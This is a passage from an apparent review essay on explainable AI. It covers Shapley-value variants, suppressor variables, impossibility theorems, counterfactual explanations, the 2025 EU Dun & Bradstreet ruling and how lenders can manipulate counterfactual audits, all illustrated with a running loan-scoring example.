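Heskes and colleagues object to both marginal and conditional values. Marginal values leave out indirect effects. In a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., they compared 10 October and 3 December 2012, two days with temperatures of about 13 degrees and predictions of 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The marginal values were nearly the same for both days, though 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December. The causal values differed between the days because they attributed part of the prediction to season. Conditional values also distinguish season from temperature, but they treat every correlation alike, including the one between warm weather and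 summer, even though warm weather doesn't cause summer.

Using only the orders with causes first also has a drawback, because adding a causal link with no effect can change the explanation. Heskes and colleagues take a network whose output is 1 when exactly one of two independent inputs is 1. When the output is 1, each input gets a value of one quarter. If someone then declares that the first input causes the second, with an effect of zero, the asymmetric values become zero for the first input and one half for the second. The symmetric causal values do not change.

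I don't think either side can win this argument outright, because an applicant might reasonably ask either question. If she asks whether the bank's model read her sex, she needs the approach of Janzing and colleagues, and an unused input should get a value of zero. If she asks whether being a woman lowered her score by way of a lower salary, she can't find out from marginal values, including a zero for sex, and somebody has to supply a causal order.

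### Suppressor variables

People often use attributions to find out which features are related to the outcome the model predicts. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) uses a two-input example to show why this can fail even when the attribution describes the model correctly.

The outcome z is either +1 or −1. The first input is a noisy measurement of z, x₁ = z + η, where the noise η is independent of z. The second input is the noise alone, x₂ = η. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers z perfectly. On its own, x₂ predicts z no better than chance, but its coefficient is as large in magnitude as that of x₁. People do the same subtraction when they weigh a dog by standing on the scales with it and then without it. They need to know their own weight, even though it doesn't predict the dog's.

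A feature like x₂ is a suppressor variable, which improves predictions by removing irrelevant variation from another feature. In the more general version that Wilming and colleagues analyse, its weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature. They derived the outputs of the common methods and found that gradients, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients, partial dependence plots and counterfactual explanations all gave the suppressor some importance when the noise in the two inputs was correlated.

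The weight of −1 is correct. If we raise the entry for x₂ by one and leave x₁ alone, the output falls by one, so x₂ is a cause of the output. In the world, more noise would raise x₁ and x₂ together, and neither the output nor the outcome would change.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model would use age to determine whether a patient's blood pressure is high for their age, and a doctor who saw age near the top of an attribution might conclude that age matters for the disease. Similarly, if a hiring test underrates women, a model may use sex, a protected attribute, to correct the test scores, and its attribution could look like evidence of discrimination.

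Haufe and colleagues want methods for such uses to rate a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. They point out that the usual tests of faithfulness don't check for this. These tests remove a feature that the method rated as important and check whether accuracy drops, which it does when x₂ is removed, even though x₂ has no association with z. Choosing a readable model doesn't help either, because someone who reads x₁ − x₂ without knowing how the data arose would still mistake x₂ for a predictor of z.

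This is a strong objection to reading attributions as facts about the world, which Wang and colleagues found to be common, but a weaker objection to attributions themselves. A developer who wants to know which inputs the model can do without needs to see x₂ in the attributions, because the model fails without it.

One remedy uses the covariance between each input and the model's output, which measures how much the two rise and fall together in the data. In the example, the output equals z, which is unrelated to x₂, so x₂ gets an importance of zero. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extended the idea to non-linear models by converting the weights of a local approximation, such as LIME's. On a benchmark with known answers, this method gave less false importance to suppressors than the alternatives did. But looking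 at features one at a time can miss real predictors. If an outcome occurs when exactly one of two coins lands heads, neither coin alone helps predict it, but the two together determine it.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, try to keep the combinations and remove the false associations. In their example, a doctor tests for diabetes by measuring blood glucose, and the patient has eaten breakfast against instructions:

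glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

Diabetes is coded as 1 for the 15% of patients who have it and 0 for the rest. A glucose reading of 129 after a breakfast with 10 grams of carbohydrates almost certainly means diabetes, since we would expect 89 without it. After 110 grams, we would expect 129 from a healthy patient. Among patients with the same glucose level, those who ate more carbohydrates are therefore less likely to have diabetes, and conventional Shapley values give carbohydrates a negative contribution. Someone could easily read this as medical advice to eat more carbohydrates. But among all patients, carbohydrate intake and diabetes are unrelated. The association appears only when we hold glucose fixed, because both of them influence it. Statisticians call this collider bias.

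Martin and Haufe change how the other features enter the calculation. When they assess carbohydrates, they set glucose by intervention, whereas the conventional method conditions on the observed glucose level. Setting glucose to 129 gives no information about what raised it, so carbohydrates get zero. They report that the causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues still give carbohydrates a negative contribution. This is because those values explain the model's prediction, and a good model does lower its estimate after a big breakfast. Martin and Haufe's values instead describe diabetes itself. They require a known causal graph (a diagram of which variables cause which) and two newly fitted models for every combination of a feature with a set of others, which limits them to small problems for now.

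### What attributions cannot settle about the model

A positive contribution doesn't mean that raising the feature would raise the output, even in the loan example, though even people who only want to know about the model often assume it does. An applicant with 35,000 in the bank would get +25,000 for her balance because she has more than average. If her salary were low enough for a refusal, more savings would still help her. In a linear model, we can at least recover the weight from the contribution and the average.

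Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that in general we can't recover even the direction of a feature's effect on the model's output. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output for some baseline. It is linear if, in a model that adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's contribution depends only on its own function.

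The reason is easiest to see in a model with a single input. Completeness then requires the input's contribution to equal the model's output minus its average output over the baseline, say +10. The model could slope upwards or downwards at this point and still return the same output. Changing the slope may shift the average, but bends elsewhere in the model can cancel that shift and keep the contribution at +10. The proof therefore assumes that the baseline includes cases outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to include those with the required bends. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption, but linear models do not.

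Under these assumptions, Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near a case and any contribution, some model has both. Suppose a user sees only the contribution and must decide whether the output rises or falls with the feature. Her worst-case chance of being right among rising models plus her worst-case chance among falling ones can't exceed 1, which a coin toss already achieves. The same limit applies to deciding whether the model responds to the feature at all. A plain gradient does better for sufficiently small changes, because it measures the slope at the case and ignores the baseline.

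A worst-case theorem may not describe the models people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For one family of very simple curves with a random coefficient, the sign of the contribution disagreed with the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and moved features by up to a tenth of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance at identifying which direction would raise the output and which features mattered locally. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was close to chance.

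They advise deciding what one wants to know and then running the model on altered inputs until the answer is clear. This takes more computation than reading a single number, and it requires access to the model, which the applicant doesn't have.

Later theorems deal with correlated features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that one number per feature fails even for very simple functions if a single group of features is correlated, and it proposes scoring whole groups instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that when features carry nearly the same information, equally accurate models can rely on different ones, and no ranking taken from a single model can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For example, the salary-only rule could match the bank's formula on every past applicant, but a faithful attribution would rank the balance first for the formula and last for the rule. According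 to the paper, SHAP computes each model's values correctly, and the problem is expecting one model's ranking to hold for the others.

### Sanity checks and disagreement

Some explanations fail the more basic requirement of depending on what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, and recomputed the saliency maps. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. A map that looks the same after either change can't explain what the network learned about the labels. Plain gradients passed these tests, but the maps from guided backpropagation, which alters the backward pass to produce sharper pictures, changed little when the higher layers were random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines the objects in a photograph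 without any learning.

People who looked at those outlines saw the dog and concluded that the network had detected it too. Researchers then adopted the randomisation test as a standard check, but a method can pass it and still mislead users. The gradient of x₁ − x₂ passes because it would change if we randomised the weights, yet a user could still mistake x₂ for a predictor. Haufe and colleagues describe a controlled 2026 study by Clark and colleagues, which found that attribution methods favour visually striking parts of an image, whether those parts carried information about the label, were a nuisance, or had been absent from the training images.

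Methods that pass the checks can still disagree, so users need to take care in choosing one. Krishna and colleagues found low rank correlations between methods in 2022. They also interviewed data scientists, many of whom had run into such conflicts and settled them by rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method. Sarpong and Commey's later list of five choices behind the numbers is more useful than such rules, because it lets a user ask why two explanations differ. Sometimes one of them is a poor approximation. But the loan example involves no approximation, and salary's share still ranges from −5,000 to −12,500 because the shares are calculated to answer different questions, so it would make no sense to take a vote among methods.

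### Explainers with an interest in the answer

A developer debugging her own model has good reason to look for the most informative explanation, but a bank that has refused a loan may not. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this difference in incentives matters more than the choice of algorithm. Most legal demands for explanation arise when the two sides have opposing interests, and the side that might face a complaint usually produces the explanation.

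Such a bank can play down a factor without lying. Suppose that women in the applicant's line of work are underpaid, and that the bank would rather not discuss salaries. It can report marginal values, in which salary accounts for a sixth of the gap, instead of the version in which it accounts for five twelfths. With integrated gradients, it could choose a baseline that reduces salary's share to zero. The applicant sees one set of numbers and can't tell that others were available. The bank can also choose a counterfactual explanation that suits its interests.

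Bordt and colleagues doubt that outside examiners can solve the problem by checking explanations. An examiner with limited access can at best confirm that an explanation is consistent with the decision. One who can query the model freely can test for discrimination directly, so doesn't need the explanation. They conclude that if a society doesn't want to leave the bank any discretion, it should forbid the bank from using a model people can't interpret for such decisions.

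Their argument is convincing when the bank chooses the explanation's settings. A regulator could remove much of that choice by fixing the method, the baseline and the treatment of unknown features in advance, although the bank would still choose the model. The argument does not count against post-hoc explanation inside a company or a laboratory, where those who explain the model and those who read the explanation want the same thing.

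### Is explainable AI causal inference in disguise?

Most of the difficulties above arise because researchers computed a number before saying what causal question it was meant to answer. Karimi draws the strongest conclusion from this, that explainable AI is "causality in disguise". He says researchers disagree about explanations because they have no ground truth to compare them with, but that one does exist, namely the true structural causal model of whatever the question concerns.

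Karimi groups the questions people ask into six, with two each about the data, how the model works, and particular decisions. He offers two theorems. The first is that anyone who has the true causal model can answer all six accurately and completely, given standard assumptions such as no hidden common causes. The second is that anyone with a different causal model will get at least one wrong.

The second theorem is weaker than it sounds, because it assumes that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the six questions, and the conclusion follows easily from that assumption. It also doesn't imply that every question requires the whole causal model. For example, we needed only the bank's formula to check the claim about 5,000 more in savings. Karimi can reply that the formula is itself a causal model, in which inputs cause outputs, and he describes research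 on the internal computations of networks as causal discovery of this kind. That is fair, but it means that we can often obtain the ground truth for questions about the model, and that the hard cases are those that involve the world.

The obvious objection in those cases is that hardly anyone has the causal model. Frye and colleagues call full knowledge of it "exceedingly rare" in machine learning, where a dataset may have thousands of features, and Heskes and colleagues call the requirement "hardly realistic". Karimi accepts this. Hidden common causes can mislead the methods that infer causal structure from data, and the number of samples these methods need can grow exponentially with the number of variables. He compares the true causal model to the best possible classifier for a problem, which researchers also use as a standard without ever having it. He would rather see the field work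 openly on one hard problem than produce more methods with no way of telling whether they succeed. He also allows that attributions based on correlation may be enough for spotting patterns or anomalies when nobody plans to intervene.

He also discusses the objection that structural causal models may not match how people think. People reason about objects, forces and what a reasonable person would have done, which are hard to express as equations over a fixed list of variables. Even a correct causal model might therefore need a lot of translation before it helped anyone.

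Partial causal knowledge is often the practical compromise. Frye and colleagues needed to know only that four features came before eight others, and Heskes and colleagues require a rough causal order plus a judgement about which correlations come from hidden common causes. That judgement can decide the result. Suppose that a pay rise does nothing for people's savings, and that the two are correlated only because family wealth raises both. The bank's records, and therefore the conditional values, could be the same as before. But setting the salary would no longer change the balance, so the causal values would return to −5,000 and −25,000. A lender who had assumed that salary drives savings would have overstated salary's contribution by 3,750, or by 7,500 with causes first, and could not have detected the error from the records.

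## Counterfactual explanations: definition, search and the case for them

A counterfactual explanation describes another application that the model would have treated differently. A feature attribution, by contrast, divides a score among the inputs, and the shares depend on assumptions that the applicant can't see.

Wachter and colleagues, who proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017, define one as a statement in two parts: the model returned score p because certain variables had certain values, and if those variables had had other values while all others stayed the same, it would have returned score p′. They took the idea from the philosophy of knowledge, where some hold that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. They adapted this to explain beliefs that may be false, such as trusting someone because she is a Capricorn.

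Many statements fit this definition. Our applicant would have got the loan with a million dollars in the bank, but telling her so would be useless. Wachter and colleagues therefore look for the "closest possible world", the smallest change to the input that produces the desired output. For the loan, the simplest candidates are changing only her salary, to 100,000, or only her balance, to 30,000.

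### The search

Training adjusts the weights to fit the data. Wachter and colleagues instead hold the weights fixed and adjust the input:

minimise over x′: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), for increasing values of λ

Here x is the original case, x′ the altered one, f the model and y′ the target output. The first term penalises outputs far from the target, and the second penalises distance from the original case. The weight λ sets the trade-off between them. The search starts with a small λ, finds the best x′, raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to the target.

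Let the target for the loan be a score of zero, and measure distance in a way that makes savings the cheaper input to change (the exact figures come below). The search then leaves the salary alone and gives these results:

| λ | Balance in the altered application | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 25,000 | −25,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 28,000 | −10,000 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 29,800 | −1,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 29,980 | −100 |

At the smallest λ, any change raises the distance term by more than it lowers the prediction term, so the search returns her own application. As λ grows, the answer approaches 30,000, but the distance term keeps it slightly below. Every row is therefore strictly still a refusal, and the answer has to be rounded up to get an approval.

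The loan's score is linear, so the search has only one best answer. With a neural network, the search can get stuck in a local minimum, a point that is better than nearby points but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues start from several random points and keep the best result. They suggest offering the other minima as alternative explanations.

### How the metric decides the explanation

Dollars of salary and years of employment have no common unit, so the distance d needs a scale for each feature. Wachter and colleagues use the median absolute deviation (MAD). To find it for salaries, take the median salary, work out how far each applicant's salary is from it, and take the median of those differences. The distance is then

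d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

A given change in a feature counts as smaller the more that feature varies among applicants. Measuring this variation with medians rather than standard deviations keeps a few millionaires from distorting the scale.

Suppose the MAD is 20,000 for salaries and 10,000 for balances, as in the table above. Raising the salary to 100,000 is a distance of 25,000 / 20,000 = 1.25, and raising the balance to 30,000 is a distance of 5,000 / 10,000 = 0.5, so the bank tells the applicant that her savings were too low. If the MADs are instead 25,000 and 4,000, the distances become 1.0 and 1.25, and the bank tells her that her salary was too low. The explanation changes because the other applicants' salaries and balances are spread differently, even though her application and the formula are the same. In general, the search picks the change in balance whenever the MAD of salaries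 is less than five times the MAD of balances.

The nearest granted application also depends on the form of the distance. If we square the scaled differences before adding them, using the first pair of MADs, the nearest granted application has about 3,450 more in salary and 4,310 more in savings. Squaring penalizes one large change more than several small ones. Adding absolute differences tends to concentrate the change in a few features, which makes the explanation shorter. This is one reason Wachter and colleagues prefer it.

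They show the effect of scaling on their law school model, whose three inputs are earlier grades, an entrance exam score and race. They searched for changes that would have given each of five students an average prediction. With unscaled squared distances, the search mostly changed the earlier grades, because these span only a few points. Once the search had to choose one of the two race codes in the data, it proposed grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. With MAD scaling, it changed the exam scores but not the earlier grades. It also changed the race of both black students to white.

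Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object that no scale taken from training data measures how hard a change would be for the applicant. In one lender's data, a year in the same job might count as much as 5,000 dollars of income, and in a competitor's, as much as 10,000. The two lenders would then give the same person different explanations, and neither figure would reflect how hard it would be for her to earn more. Wachter and colleagues call their metric only a first choice, to be refined for each task, but refining it requires knowledge about the applicant that a lender seldom has.

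### Sparsity, plausibility, actionability and diversity

Later methods use criteria besides small distance. A counterfactual is sparse if it changes few features, plausible if it resembles a real case, and actionable if it changes only what the person could change. A set of counterfactuals is diverse if its members differ from one another.

Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiCE, a method that searches for k counterfactuals c₁ to cₖ at once by minimising

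(1/k) Σ loss(f(cᵢ)) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ × det(K), where Kᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ))

The determinant det(K) measures diversity. For two counterfactuals a distance D apart, it equals 1 − 1/(1 + D)², which is zero if they are identical. With MADs of 20,000 for salary and 10,000 for balance, the determinant is 0.02 for the pair "balance 30,000" and "balance 30,100", and 0.87 for "balance 30,000" and "salary 100,000".

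DiCE also replaces the squared loss with a hinge loss. Many classifiers return a probability between 0 and 1, and a squared loss with a target of 1 keeps pushing the case towards certainty long after the decision has changed. The hinge loss falls to zero once the probability reaches about 73%, safely past 50%.

Sparsity is hard to include in the objective because the number of changed features changes in whole steps, so the search has no gradient to follow. DiCE instead increases sparsity after the search, by undoing small changes one at a time for as long as the decision stays reversed. For actionability, the user can set constraints that hold a feature fixed or limit its range, for example by ruling out incomes above 200,000.

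To keep counterfactuals plausible, some methods add a term that penalises distance from the real data. Wachter and colleagues explain that the smallest change that alters an image classifier's answer is often invisible to people, and seems to work because the altered image lies slightly outside the space of real images. The model does give the altered image a new label, but a person comparing the two images learns nothing from them.

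These requirements conflict, as the loan example shows. Suppose again that everyone's balance is 30% of salary plus 2,500. Then no real applicant matches the sparse answer, a salary of 75,000 and a balance of 30,000. The nearest granted application that fits the pattern has a salary of 85,000 and a balance of 28,000. It changes two features instead of one, and its distance is 0.8 instead of 0.5.

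Making counterfactuals more diverse also moves them further from the original case. In tests on four datasets, Mothilal and colleagues found that DiCE almost always produced as many different valid counterfactuals as they requested, up to ten. On one set of loan data, the numerical features varied up to eleven times as much as with simpler methods. But the counterfactuals were further from the original cases.

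Limiting counterfactuals to actionable changes can hide evidence that an auditor needs. In data on bail decisions, one of DiCE's counterfactuals was that the defendant would have got bail if he had been white. Nobody can act on that, but it suggests that the model may be biased. If the user holds race constant to get more practical advice, DiCE will no longer produce counterfactuals that show this.

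Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, list nine properties that one might want and prove that certain combinations are logically impossible. For example, no method can always return an explanation, include only values that differ from the person's own, and guarantee that everyone with those values gets a different decision. "Balance 30,000" reverses the decision for our applicant, but someone with that balance who earns 50,000 would still be refused. "Balance 45,000" would work for every applicant, whatever their salary, but she would have to save 20,000 more instead of 5,000. For some models and cases, no such guaranteed explanation exists. Amgoud and Cooper find that nearly all existing methods guarantee only that the change works for the person in question if their other values stay the same.

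### Do people ask for contrasts?

One argument for counterfactual explanations is based on how people ask questions. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed work in philosophy and psychology and concluded that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they leave the alternative unsaid. This alternative, called the foil, determines which answers are good. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "Because she was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one when the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that too.

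Not everyone accepts that all explanations are contrastive. Miller cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who think people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity, with no foil in mind. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites the philosopher Ruben, who doubts that causal explanations must be contrastive and thinks traditional theories could account for the contrast even if they were. These objections matter little for a refused loan applicant, whose foil is presumably the loan they had hoped to get.

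A more serious difficulty is that a foil is a different outcome, while a counterfactual explanation describes a different input. The distinction blurs when a model can only grant or refuse, as *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes, but it matters when there are more possible outcomes. Lenders also set interest rates, for example, and Barocas and colleagues describe a borrower who wants a loan only at a low rate. If the bank tells her what would have got her a loan at a high rate, she may not realise that it has answered a different question. An applicant might also ask why the bank refused her when it lent to her colleague, but the nearest granted application may look nothing like the colleague's. The research on contrasts therefore supports answering the applicant's own question, which the bank can find out only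 by asking her.

### Can the model stay secret?

Companies like counterfactual explanations partly because they can provide them without publishing their models. Wachter and colleagues hoped that this would remove a major obstacle to a legal right to explanation. A single counterfactual reveals very little, but the usual remedy for an unhelpful one is to offer several, and Barocas and colleagues point out that enough of them will eventually expose the model. Two are enough for our bank if the applicant knows that its rule is linear in salary and balance. "Salary 100,000" and "balance 30,000" give her two points on a straight line, from which she can work out exactly whom the bank accepts. Models with more inputs take more queries, but the conflict between helpfulness and secrecy remains.

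Secrecy also limits what a person can contest. A counterfactual that changes someone's race is evidence that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race played no part. The law school model used race for every student, yet none of the counterfactuals for white students changed it. Wachter and colleagues accept this limit and recommend large-scale statistical analysis to find systematic bias.

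### Is a short answer enough?

A counterfactual explanation usually fits in a sentence, which makes it easier to understand than a list of weights. It is short because it leaves out every input that doesn't change, and some of those may be important. Barocas and colleagues compare it with the notices that American law already requires from lenders, which give the main reasons for a refusal, in practice up to four. One method in the official guidance is to choose the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average. Our applicant scores 5,000 points below the average on salary and 25,000 below on balance, so the main reason under this method is her balance. With MADs of 25,000 and 4,000, the counterfactual changes her salary instead. Barocas and colleagues think a list of main reasons is meant to show people what counted against them, while a counterfactual is meant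 to show what would have been enough to change the result. An applicant who is given only a counterfactual may never learn which feature hurt her most.

Readers can also infer too much from a short explanation. Told that 30,000 would have been enough, they will naturally assume that 35,000 would be too. That is true of our bank's formula, but Barocas and colleagues warn that a model might favour people with two to four years in their current job and reject those with five or more. Unless the model's owner has ruled out such reversals, the explanation is reliable only at the exact values it gives.

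### Does it point to something to do?

Most people would find "save 5,000 more" more useful than a Shapley value of −25,000. But Barocas and colleagues show that a change to a feature may not correspond to a single action, and that an action can affect several features. Someone who needs a higher income could wait for a raise or change jobs. Changing jobs would reset their length of employment, which the model may also use and the explanation may not have mentioned. Whether such advice works depends on causal relationships in the world, which a later section discusses.

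Wachter and colleagues also have in mind checking the bank's records for mistakes, a use that needs no advice. Correcting a wrong balance doesn't change the salary, so here it is right to change one input and hold the others fixed. The case for counterfactual explanations is strongest for this use, because they give an exact, checkable fact about the model to someone who knows her own circumstances better than the bank does.

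### The European Court's ruling

In 2017 Wachter and colleagues wrote that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union took a different view in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The assessment company told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed indicated very good credit, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

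The Court relied on the GDPR's right of access, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. It held that this gives them a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let them understand which of their data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. A company that claims trade secrets must show the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the interests on both sides. National law can't automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake, as an Austrian provision did.

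One paragraph of the judgment comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations. The Court wrote that, for profiling of this kind, the Austrian court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the customer how far "a variation in the personal data" would have led to a different result. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says more loosely that such information "could in particular be appropriate". Both versions permit such explanations but don't require them. Neither mentions a nearest case or a distance metric, so a company could perhaps also comply by describing how the result changes across a range of values.

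A single counterfactual may not be enough under the same judgment. If the bank tells our applicant only that 5,000 more in savings would have reversed its decision, she can't tell whether it used her salary, age or address. The safer reading is that a company should list the data it used and say how changes in them would have altered the result.

### Many answers to one question

If the median absolute deviations are 25,000 for salary and 5,000 for balance, the two counterfactuals for the loan are both at a distance of 1.0. Every mixture of the two is also at that distance, such as 12,500 more in salary and 2,500 more in balance. Exact ties are rare in practice, but search results often differ. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that different methods, and even repeated runs of one method, can return different valid counterfactuals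 for the same model and person.

Whoever produces the explanation can therefore choose among true statements. The bank in the last section could report the balance to avoid discussing women's salaries. Barocas and colleagues add that a lender could base its explanation on whichever interest rate earns it the most. Offering a diverse set of counterfactuals leaves less room for such choices, though someone still decides what goes into the set. A regulator could instead fix the metric and the search procedure in advance, as it could fix the settings for attributions.

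### When the model changes

A counterfactual describes how one particular model behaves. Developers can often choose among several models that predict almost equally well, and *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) reports that counterfactuals from one often fail on another. If the bank switched to the earlier salary-only rule, which grants loans to applicants earning at least 85,000, raising her balance to 30,000 would no longer get our applicant the loan.

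The more plausible answer, a salary of 85,000 and a balance of 28,000, would succeed under both. It lies where the bank has data, and models trained on the same data tend to agree there. In *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020) likewise found, using real data, that counterfactuals close to the data held up better across models than sparse ones. They also proved that such counterfactuals require larger changes to the input under any one fixed model, and they question the common view that recommendations should always be sparse. *ElliCE* (2026) proposes a method for finding counterfactuals that provably work for a set of nearly equally good models.

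Lenders also retrain their models as the economy and borrowers' behaviour change. Suppose the applicant spends a year saving 5,000, and meanwhile the bank raises the 225,000 in its formula to 230,000. Her score is now −5,000, and the bank refuses her again. A safety margin would have helped, since a balance of 31,000 passes under both formulas, but nobody knows beforehand how large it should be. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues want the law to treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise, so that the bank must lend to anyone who makes the recommended changes. This would protect the applicant completely, but the bank would have to grant some loans that its newer model predicts will fail. An expiry date on the promise would limit the number of such loans.

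### Manipulation

A dishonest lender can go further and build a model that makes the search itself misleading. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) considered audits that compare how far men and women must change to get a loan. Many search methods, including DiCE and the method of Wachter and colleagues, improve a candidate step by step and can end up in different local minima depending on where they start. Slack and colleagues trained neural networks to exploit this. An auditor who ran the usual search found similar distances for both groups. But after a small, secret change to the favoured group's data, such as a half-year change in a man's age, the same search found much nearer counterfactuals for that group.

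Slack and colleagues tested four search methods on data about German borrowers and about crime in American communities. The secret change cut the average distance for the favoured group by a factor of about 2 for the borrowers and between 2 and 20 for the communities. The manipulated models were at most 3.3 percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones, so their accuracy would not have revealed the manipulation. The attack assumes that the lender knows which search method the auditor uses, which the researchers consider realistic because regulators often publish their tests.

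Three defences reduced the advantage on the communities data. Adding random noise to the starting point reduced it from a factor of about 20 to 1.2, but the model's accuracy fell to 75%, compared with 81% for an ordinary model. Letting the search change fewer features also helped, with little loss of accuracy. Using a network with a quarter as many parameters helped too, but accuracy fell from 80% to 72%.

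This attack does not work on the loan formula, because a search on a linear score reaches the same minimum distance from any starting point. The attack works only if the search can miss the nearest counterfactual, so Slack and colleagues call for methods that are guaranteed to find it. With such a method, an auditor could trust the distance she measured, although she would still have to choose a distance metric.

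## Whether counterfactual explanations identify the causes of a decision

Suppose a regulator has fixed the metric, and the bank uses a search that always finds the nearest counterfactual. Our applicant can then trust the statement that 5,000 more in savings would have got her the loan. She will probably go further and conclude that her low savings caused the refusal. Chou and colleagues deny that most counterfactual explanations support conclusions like this. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

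1. An explanation of a decision must give people a causal understanding of it.
2. An algorithm can provide that understanding only if it rests on a formal theory of causality, such as Pearl's.
3. Hardly any counterfactual algorithm rests on one.
4. These algorithms therefore produce spurious correlations instead of causes and effects, and their explanations may be biased or wrong.

Chou and colleagues support the third premise with a table of 25 algorithms, only one of which they mark as causal. That algorithm, by Karimi and colleagues, uses a partial causal model of a person's circumstances to find actions that would reverse a decision. Chou and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for the first premise is more mixed, citing experiments by Zheng and colleagues in which causal information helped people make decisions about unfamiliar tasks but did not help people who already knew the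 subject.

A counterfactual search can identify a cause of a model's decision without a theory of causality. An electrician who has never thought about causality can flip switches one at a time and find out which one controls the lamp. A counterfactual search does much the same with a model. It changes the balance from 25,000 to 30,000, leaves the salary alone and runs the model again. If the decision changes, the change in the balance must be the cause, because nothing else changed.

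The charge of spurious correlation is more justified when the search uses a stand-in for the model. Some algorithms in the review fit a small decision tree or a linear model around the case and take their counterfactuals from that simpler model. If the stand-in for our bank's model were the salary-only rule, the explanation would be that a salary of 85,000 with the same balance would have been enough. Running the real model once on those values would reveal the error.

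Chou and colleagues also switch between two kinds of cause, and their argument is convincing only if the reader misses the switch. They first describe the goal as understanding "why certain features contributed to a specific prediction", which concerns causes of the output. In their conclusion, they object that current systems find "relationships between features through correlation rather than causation", which concerns causes in the world. The objection is true, since a search on the bank's formula can't reveal that people who earn more also save more. But the applicant doesn't need to know that to understand why the bank refused her.

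### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

Researchers in causal inference and explainable AI both use the word "counterfactual", so it is easy to miss that they use it differently. As the first section explained, researchers in causal inference start with a condition and estimate its outcome, while those in explainable AI start with an outcome and look for a condition that would produce it. Shmueli and colleagues attribute many other differences between the fields to these two uses.

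| | Causal inference | Explainable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What would the outcome have been? | Which input would have changed the output? |
| Subject | Usually the average of a group | Usually one person |
| What researchers change | The treatment, or the model of how it works | The data they enter into a fixed model |
| Main assumptions | How the data arose | The model is available and always gives the same output for the same input |
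| How they judge an answer | Standard errors and robustness checks | Closeness, brevity and feasibility |

Most of these differences arise because nobody can observe the same person under two treatments. If a lender wants to know whether a course on saving makes borrowers more likely to repay, it can't watch one borrower both take the course and not take it. Researchers have to compare groups and assume, for example, that no hidden factor affects both who takes the course and who repays. A model's owner can observe both outcomes by entering the other values and checking the output.

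The practice is also slightly older than the paper by Wachter and colleagues. Shmueli and colleagues, who include David Martens, credit a 2014 paper by Martens and Provost on classifying websites. To explain why a classifier had labelled a site as adult content, that paper listed words whose removal would have changed the label. Wachter and colleagues later extended the idea to tables of data. Shmueli and colleagues class the relationship between input and output as correlation, but they also write that a counterfactual explanation describes "what causes the model" to make a prediction.

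### What counts as a cause

To answer Chou and colleagues, we need a definition of a cause. Wachter and colleagues' phrase "closest possible world" recalls the philosopher David Lewis, who held that a counterfactual is true if its "then" part holds in the closest world where its "if" part holds. A counterfactual may be true in this sense without identifying a cause.

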